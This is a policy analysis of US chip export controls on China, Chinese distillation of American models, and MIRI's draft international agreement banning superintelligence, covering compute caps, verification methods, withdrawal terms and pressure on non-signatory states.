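The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is an American company. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. In May the bureau had told bona fide operators that they did not have to shut down existing operations. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

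Businesses reacted before any court could rule on those claims. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published Nanos and colleagues' article, counts $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. Much of that cost falls on companies in countries that had no part in writing the rule.

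According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority over remote use. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law.

### Do the controls build up China's own industry?

Critics, including Nvidia, say the controls help the industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or a smaller Chinese company, which gives those companies revenue and their engineers experience. Mills reports that Chinese companies held 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. If this continues, the United States will have used up its leverage creating a competitor it cannot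 cut off. The argument may still be right even though Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in it.

Market share exaggerates the growth in Chinese chip output. Suppose Chinese companies make 20 chips and Nvidia supplies 380, which gives the Chinese companies 5 per cent of the market. If the controls cut Nvidia's supply to 29, the Chinese share rises to 41 per cent even though Chinese companies still make only 20 chips. Actual Chinese output has grown, but from a low base. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI.

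Defenders of the controls also point out that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, so easier American rules would not necessarily have kept Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia. Spending more cannot by itself make up for the machines China is unable to buy. Chinese companies have also turned to foreign factories to make their chips. In 2024 TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a component matching its order was found in a Huawei processor. The November rule leaves TSMC and similar manufacturers fewer ways to accept such customers.

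The reply is convincing for the next few years, mainly because of the limits on machines. It is weaker over a longer period, since the controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to solve the problem. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that doubled its own output every year would still fall further behind its rivals. But if a ban set a fixed compute limit, that country could still become able to break it.

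### Learning from American models

Distillation gets around the controls without any banned chips. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which avoids much of the research and computation that went into the stronger model. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), describes millions of requests, many sent through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide the customer's location. It says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

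The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but their advisory does not measure how much distillation contributed. Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. This discrepancy does not disprove the general accusation, which covers six companies and many models.

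The advisory asks American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This makes the companies responsible for enforcement, which they must do without cutting off ordinary customers who also ask many questions.

Under a worldwide ban, distillation would matter less at the frontier. It mainly helps a developer catch up with a model that already exists, and if the ban held, there would be no forbidden model to copy. Distillation would still help a country reach the permitted limit with less compute, leaving more for going beyond it.

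### What the controls have achieved

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the capability gap between American and Chinese models was narrowing in July 2026, after almost four years of controls. Chinese developers had been renting and smuggling chips on a large scale and learning from American models throughout that period, so the controls' apparent failure is little evidence of how controls without those loopholes would perform.

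Reports since November suggest that the tighter rules are slowing Chinese AI developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but may delay it until 2027 (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). Jing Yang, a journalist at The Information, says that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on (Leong, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, 2026). Chinese models could lag by up to nine months (Ahmed, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

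If Moonshot makes the same progress with each release but takes twice as long, it will fall about six months further behind its rivals every year. That would be a large effect, but it assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, which has not happened. The forecasts for Moonshot and Z.AI also come from unnamed people who spoke within days of the rule taking effect. American companies were blocking distillation at the same time, so nobody can yet separate the effects of the two. A developer may also find it convenient to blame the American government for a late product.

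Even the most pessimistic of these reports describes only a delay, and none suggests that a Chinese company will stop developing frontier AI. Better evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when data centres that already serve Chinese customers must either have a licence or stop serving them.

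## The draft superintelligence agreement and how compliance would be checked

Unlike the American chip controls, a ban on superintelligence would have to bind both the United States and China, and each would want evidence that the other was obeying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of such a ban in November 2025. MIRI is a Berkeley research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses, and they accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

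MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, outlines a gradual path to adoption. States would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure lines between officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The safety channel and "minimum guardrails" that the United States and China agreed to in autumn 2026 belong near the start of that path.

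### What the draft agreement would forbid

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft agreement limits the number of operations used to train it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

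The main cap is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone could keep using models from before the ban, partly because developers have published many of them and nobody could recall the copies. The cap on further training would prevent large improvements to those models.

Before a training run that needs approval, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and estimate how many operations the run would take. The inspectors would check that the run used only methods from an approved list, and officials could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Officials could also exempt work they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

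Inspectors can check these limits only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

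Inspectors would also need to monitor chip factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan, whose disputed status makes it hard to include in a treaty led by Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement that includes the United States.

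The draft would also restrict research and let parties act against states outside the agreement, as a last resort by force.

### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The two countries would fund the regular budget and appoint the head of a technical body, which would keep the chip register and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

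Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the search first, and it could act only by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. Either could also block a ruling that it had cheated. The mixed courts that judged slave ships used a lottery to settle disagreements, but the draft has no equivalent.

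In practice each power would rely on its own intelligence agencies. The draft allows for this and requires the technical body to give both governments everything it collects. Other members would have much less protection, because the two council members could amend the treaty without them. If the United States and China secretly agreed to break the rules together, no institution in the draft could stop them.

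### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent use, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3 × 10^21 operations, so reaching 10^24 FLOP in that time takes about 320 such chips.

At 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $10 million, which a small company could afford. Their number is also 20 times the registration limit, so just keeping them at an undeclared site would break the agreement. Someone with only 16 chips would need about five years for the same run.

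Scher and colleagues put that figure at two years. They assume the chips are in use 50 per cent of the time and calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed. On those assumptions, roughly 130 chips could finish a forbidden run in 90 days.

Sixteen chips can exceed the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in one to three weeks. A run of that size needs approval, but the chips do not have to be registered, so for such runs the draft relies mostly on the chip owners' honesty.

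Better algorithms would weaken all these limits. The commentary estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 320 chips at the start would need about 107 after one year, 36 after two and 12 after three. By then an unregistered cluster could train it in 90 days.

Officials could lower the limits as algorithms improve, but not for long. A limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of an H100 after four years, which some home computers can match. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

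### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors could look for hidden data centres or keep track of every chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a search for one huge building could miss a run in twenty small ones. The chips all come from a few factories, which should make them easier to track.

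Inspectors would record each chip when it was made and track it through packaging, sale and installation. They would later visit random samples to check that the chips were still at their registered locations, and cameras could monitor the doors between visits. Missing chips would be a sign that someone was building a secret cluster. Inspectors could start this work without new technology if governments gave them access.

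The main weakness in checking compliance is the chips that already exist. Sales records would help find them, but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China. China also has its own chipmakers, and a government might hide part of their output.

Even very good counting could leave too many chips unaccounted for. American companies sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025. If inspectors found 99 per cent of them, the missing 1 per cent would equal 200,000 H100s, enough for more than 600 clusters of 320. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of missing chips, however small their share of the total.

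### Finding data centres that nobody declared

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that large needs a substation and heavy transmission lines, which appear on satellite images, and it gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect. The 320 chips in the example use about 220 kilowatts, so satellites are unlikely to detect them.

The table shows Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would need for a forbidden training run, and when authorities would have registered those clusters.

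| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

Under the schedule, authorities would register clusters of most sizes at about the time they could finish a forbidden run. But the schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

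The largest sites are easy to find, but finding them is useful only if inspectors can also control how they are used, because their owners could break the cap within hours. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a cheating state to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use.

A government could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, or build it underground. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American think tank RAND, therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement. But hiding from satellites can create other risks for the government. Few companies have built a data centre underwater, for example, and if a government hired one of them, the company's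 staff could leak the secret.

Inspections need no new technology, and an inspector who gets inside a large data centre will recognise it immediately. But someone first has to suspect the right building, and the council has to approve the search before the owner has time to move the chips.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is running an existing model for customers or training a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into four claims to check: the owner did the work it declared, the work was legal, the declared chips did nothing else, and there are no undeclared clusters. The system is only as reliable as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat will target whichever claim is easiest to fake.

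One method resembles a financial audit. The owner of the chips keeps a log of every job they run, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. If the results differ, the log is false. Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much work the chips did in total, so inspectors can look for unlogged work.

Owners could hide forbidden work within the sensors' margin of error. If that margin were 5 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, the owner of a site with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 500, which is enough to complete a forbidden run in 90 days. Owners might also write code or data that makes a false log pass the test. Engineers still have to develop the sensors, the trusted computers and better tests for faked work.

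Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips and record samples of the data passing through. Training and ordinary use produce different traffic, so inspectors could use the samples to detect a false declaration. Capturing all the traffic, however, would require redesigning hardware that chip companies keep secret. The devices could also be used for spying, so both governments would need to examine how they are designed and made.

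The most precise evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could produce a signed record of each job. Versions of this feature are common, but hackers have often defeated similar protections. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security rating. A government with its own chip factories could do much more. Replacing four million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

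A simpler approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a chatbot's answer is only a few words. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The chips could still run a chatbot but would be very inefficient for training a large model together. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, plus inspectors to check that nobody restores the fast links. It would stop working if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, so the draft would restrict that research too.

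If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can easily check today whether chips are off, but the owner would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around the methods based on chips and attached devices until engineers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one kind of attached device, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years. Funders gave $4.1 million for research on such devices in 2024, less than half the price of the 320 chips in the example.

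In addition, Baker and colleagues designed the methods in the RAND paper to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the draft agreement would ban even a run that a few hundred chips could finish in that time.

### Informants, interviews and spies

Governments could use informants, interviews and intelligence agencies immediately. All three can expose almost any violation, from a hidden building to a false log, because large AI projects need many people, any of whom might notice it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff, who might also notice a violation.

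The draft would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does. The regulator gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inconsistent answers in interviews might expose people who would never volunteer information. Spying and intercepting messages require no cooperation from the suspect.

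But a government can choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. It may also need fewer people as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to build the data centres and run the organisation, but a smaller team would include fewer possible informants.

### Restricting research

Researchers can often test a new idea on very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. Eight H100s is half the draft's registration limit, so researchers could legally use unregistered chips to find methods that would make the limits obsolete.

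This is less alarming because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some important ones show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers will often need a large cluster to prove that a method works, and inspectors can see them there. Scher therefore puts particular value on reviewing the code for every training run on monitored chips. If the code contained an unfamiliar method, inspectors would ask where it came from. A secret laboratory could still invent the method, but using it in declared data centres would risk detection.

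The draft would ban work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Less dangerous work close to what is banned could continue under supervision. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and some companies would have foreign auditors on site. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter most number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a government to monitor.

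The law itself would probably deter much of the research, because companies and investors would leave a field where the work could lead to prison. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. With research at full strength, 16 chips could match in less than three years what 320 could do at the start. At a tenth of the effort, this would take about 27 years if the yearly rate of improvement fell in proportion, which is a generous assumption.

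This estimate assumes that people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing AI systems could advance superintelligence much on their own. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few experts. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but anyone with the files can copy a model. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem, and automated research would make them more dangerous.

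Research limits would also restrict what people may study and say. The closest precedent is the American rule that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional. A government could also use the same interviews and monitoring software against its critics. Scher, who works at MIRI and supports a halt, is still unsure how easily countries could verify research limits.

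### Can anyone prove that nothing is there?

The history of arms control gives sceptics good reason to doubt that compliance can be checked reliably. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to develop them for most of the next two decades. Western governments learned its scale largely from a scientist who defected in 1989. That treaty had no inspection system, but inspections do not always settle whether a state is complying. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly over weapons that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist.

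The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which the inspected state cannot refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever asked for one. Governments may have felt no need, or feared the political damage of making an accusation and finding nothing. The draft agreement depends on a similar power but makes it harder to use, because both council members have to agree. An AI project is also harder to find than many older weapons programmes, since its only easily noticed physical parts are chips and data centres.

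Supporters reply that inspectors only have to make a large secret project likely to fail, not prove that nothing is hidden. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking: features in the chips, devices on the cables, power meters and other sensors, informants, interviews and intelligence. If each layer independently had a 30 per cent chance of catching a project, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent, leaving an 88 per cent chance of discovery.

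That result depends heavily on the layers being independent. The three that governments could use today would catch the project 66 per cent of the time if they were independent. But they rely largely on people, so a small, well-guarded team might defeat all three in the same way, and the chance of discovery would then be close to 30 per cent. In the payoff table for two rivals without a shared fear of disaster, that would reduce a penalty of 3 to an expected penalty of 0.9. Even a state that trusts its rival will hold back only if the expected penalty is above 1.

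The supporters' argument is much stronger for large projects. A 10^26 FLOP run would need about 30,000 H100s, which would cost about $1 billion and require a large power supply, and the project would probably involve hundreds of people. Several kinds of evidence could reveal a project like that, while a run with 320 chips might leave no evidence outside one building.

Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by setting the cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so inspectors could miss a few small violations without disaster. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and better algorithms lower it toward the cap every year. The case for the draft therefore depends more on its research limits than on counting chips, and research is much harder to monitor.

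### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

The draft agreement has no end date, but its commentary suggests when governments might lift the limits. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. An internationally monitored project could then continue development cautiously. The treaty articles include none of these conditions, so the United States and China would only have to agree that it was time to lift the limits.

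Treaties normally don't name conditions for ending them completely, but the omission is awkward for this one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that named such conditions. A ban on nuclear or biological weapons can last forever without much loss, but many governments would sign an AI ban only as a delay, because they hope to have the benefits of advanced AI later.

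Every way of deciding when the ban ends has a drawback. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies that expected the ban to expire would spend the last years preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, for example by estimating the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the ban. But governments could disagree with its answer, and some would not want to give outsiders that much power. A list of technical problems to solve would be clearer, but it would give AI companies a reason to satisfy its wording whether or not the result was safe.

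Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The fixed period would let states sign before settling the hardest question, but they would be accepting conditions nobody had written yet. Supporters and opponents of the ban would both try to influence the organisation writing them.

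The proposals also differ on how quickly a state could leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke's concern is that a state outside the agreement might start to catch up, and signatories would need to respond before it overtook them. Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves, so their draft requires a year's notice, during which that state would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand control of them to the council.

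It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing that. A government that withdrew in order to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips, and the other council member could not easily take them. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later sanctions did not make it stop. The commentary mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. But governments would have to trust that their rivals could not use the switches in an ordinary dispute. The draft does not include these guarantees. Under it, a state that completed its withdrawal would become a non-party, like one that had never signed.

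## Proposals for pressing states that refuse

A state outside the draft agreement does not break a promise by training a model the agreement forbids, so the coalition would have to persuade it, pay it or stop it. The proposals range from withholding trade to bombing data centres. Supporters of a ban disagree about whether a government that understood the danger would refuse to join, and the answer affects how harsh the measures need to be.

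### Would a state that understood the danger refuse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called for a ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", a page on the book's website, they argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them. In their view, people who expect a state to defect are imagining a government that sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies.

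Under the payoffs invented earlier, a government's choice depends on how likely it thinks destruction is. Building alone was worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and destruction −10. A government that puts the chance of destruction at 5 per cent expects 3.3 from building alone, which is more than 3, so it builds. One that puts the chance at 95 per cent expects −9.3, so it holds back without being threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence clearly supports the second government's estimate. But they accept that some leaders may never be convinced, and they would use military force against a state that went ahead anyway.

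*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about enforcement. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but fears that the other will not hold back. It argues that a country that tried to build superintelligence would probably end up in conflict with its adversaries, and that once leaders understood this, their fear of conflict might be enough to enforce restraint. But leaders will fear a conflict only if they think their adversaries would fight, so the argument still relies on coercion, without a treaty to govern it.

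Other writers doubt that understanding the danger would be enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. By contrast, when the scientists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, one of their leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

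Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to work out when two rival states would pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, but both race if they are nearly level and fear losing the race more. In a third case, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In a fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

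A coalition would have to press the laggard that races. Suppose this state has a 40 per cent chance of winning if it races while the leader pauses, and a 10 per cent chance if it pauses too. These figures are invented, as is the assumption that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If winning by racing carries the model's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the laggard will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least four times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues also find that states pause more readily when the winner gains less over the loser. A coalition could therefore make racing less tempting by promising the laggard some of the benefits of AI, as well as by threatening it.

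Many governments may not think in these terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that some will see superintelligence as a race they must win, while others will dismiss the prospect of superintelligence and compete over AI for ordinary economic and strategic reasons. A government that dismisses the danger has no reason to give up a profitable industry.

Companies would also lobby governments to stay out, because those bound by the agreement would face competitors with lower costs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, points out that a company outside the coalition could make huge profits if it succeeded but would not have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone. Small countries might also balk at the cost of monitoring everyone else. Because few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful of researchers who moved to a country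 outside the coalition could help it a great deal. The better the ban worked elsewhere, the more such a country could gain by being one of the few places still hiring them.

### Making trade depend on compliance

The mildest proposals would put economic pressure on states that refuse. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would check whether a country's regulators licensed frontier models, AI developers and large data centres, and enforced those licences. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

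Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from American airports if the country's safety oversight falls below international standards. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. By its own count, 36 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012 and 76 per cent in 2022. Trager and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether money laundering decreased.

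Trager and colleagues propose certifying only countries that write the trade restrictions into their own law, to keep members from leaving it to others to punish outsiders. A government that wanted to keep trading with an outsider would risk losing its own access to members' markets. But if a country with a large market left, others might follow.

World trade rules would probably allow such restrictions, because the rules let states limit trade to protect life or essential security. A trade tribunal could still ask whether a restriction helped to achieve its goal and whether a milder one would be enough. The larger problem is that the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government determined to build superintelligence could run the project through its armed forces or intelligence agencies.

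### What the ozone treaty tested

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade penalties against states that stayed outside. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting on 1 January 1990. An earlier version published by UNEP barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-parties from 1993 and provided for a later ban on products containing them, such as refrigerators. Non-parties could avoid the penalties by showing that they followed the same limits, so the rules did not punish a state merely for refusing to sign.

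Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Its trade rules probably helped, but chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A ban on superintelligence has no substitute to offer a government that wants military supremacy, although it could offer access to safer AI.

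The protocol also shows the limits of what customs officers can enforce under such a rule. Its members considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them during manufacture, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import rule would often require the same kind of ban, though a machine part designed with help from an uncertified model looks the same as any other. Members could more easily block a chatbot or coding service sold directly from an uncertified country.

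Some producers cheated even after every state had joined the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the gas in air samples, but a secret AI training run leaves no similar trace in the air.

Trade penalties would work best on a small state that sells digital services abroad and cannot replace its customers. A middle power would suffer too, but it could look for other partners or produce more at home. The United States and China are two of the largest markets, so a trade coalition would normally need both as members.

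### A coalition without the superpowers

Under one proposal, middle powers would form an agreement without either superpower and press both to accept limits like those in the draft agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines AI middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models. These countries cannot win the AI race themselves. Their alternative to forming an agreement is to side with a superpower and hope it respects their independence after it wins, which supporters of the proposal call the "Vassal's Wager".

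The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The European Union and India alone would roughly meet both conditions. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on research, members would escalate from sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would act at once, so that the target could not concentrate its retaliation on one of them. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. If one superpower joined, the other would face isolation from most of the world economy.

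Losing export customers would probably not be enough on its own to make the United States accept the ban. Its exports are worth about 11 per cent of its GDP. If the coalition bought a third of them, a share chosen only for illustration, and then stopped completely, the direct loss would be less than 4 per cent of GDP. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and permanent supremacy with it, might tolerate that loss.

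Control over chip supplies would give the coalition much more power. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control key parts of the supply chain, and if all three cut off a superpower, it would struggle to expand its computing capacity at all. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and Washington could press each of them separately. Supporters reply that the agreement could include heavy penalties for members who gave in, and that governments which expected an American takeover would be hard to buy off. Even if they are right, the plan would need the most resolve from the countries most exposed to American pressure.

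Some writers give middle powers the opposite advice. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the critic Leicht thinks that these countries' domestic rules never constrained frontier developers much and are now counterproductive. Leicht also regards their drive for sovereignty as a misjudged reflex that leaves them on a "permanent periphery". Forethought, a research group, suggests that friendly democracies should help the United States beat China and bargain for protection while it still needs them. It warns that otherwise America might one day produce 99 per cent of the world's output. But a country that dominant could ignore promises it made when it was weaker, and its allies would have nothing left to bargain with.

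### Chips as reward and penalty

The MIRI draft begins with the United States and China on the same side, which makes the economic pressure much stronger. Members would deny non-parties AI chips and the machines to make them, and could block their AI services. In return for joining, a country could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs covered. These two countries would do most of the early monitoring, when it would be most expensive.

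The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects countries outside the coalition to have fewer useful chips as their existing ones fail or become obsolete. But better algorithms could offset this, because they cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. A country that lost half its chips every year, far more than normal wear would destroy, could still train a more capable model each year. Denying these countries chips therefore works for long only if research outside the coalition also slows.

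Members would try to keep researchers from helping states outside the agreement. The draft's ban on research would apply to members' citizens abroad, so a scientist who moved to a non-party could face arrest on a visit home. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away.

These measures could cripple a frontier project in a small state, which would have few chips and no way to make more. They would slow a middle power unless it had already bought a large stock of chips. China has continued to develop frontier AI despite four years of American controls, although it would find this harder if the whole supply chain took part in the controls.

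### Protective actions

If pressure failed, Article XII of the draft would allow "protective actions". A member with "credible evidence" that any state or group was building superintelligence, or was about to, could act to stop it. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could use cyber operations, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force.

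Scher and colleagues would require the action to be necessary and proportionate, and to harm civilians as little as practical. The attacker would also have to publish a statement of what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government.

But the draft does not require the attacker to ask the Executive Council beforehand, so the attacker would be the first to judge its own evidence. The council would review the action later, but the United States or China could block any finding against itself. A member facing a complaint would have five days to explain itself, while the draft gives a non-party no such chance.

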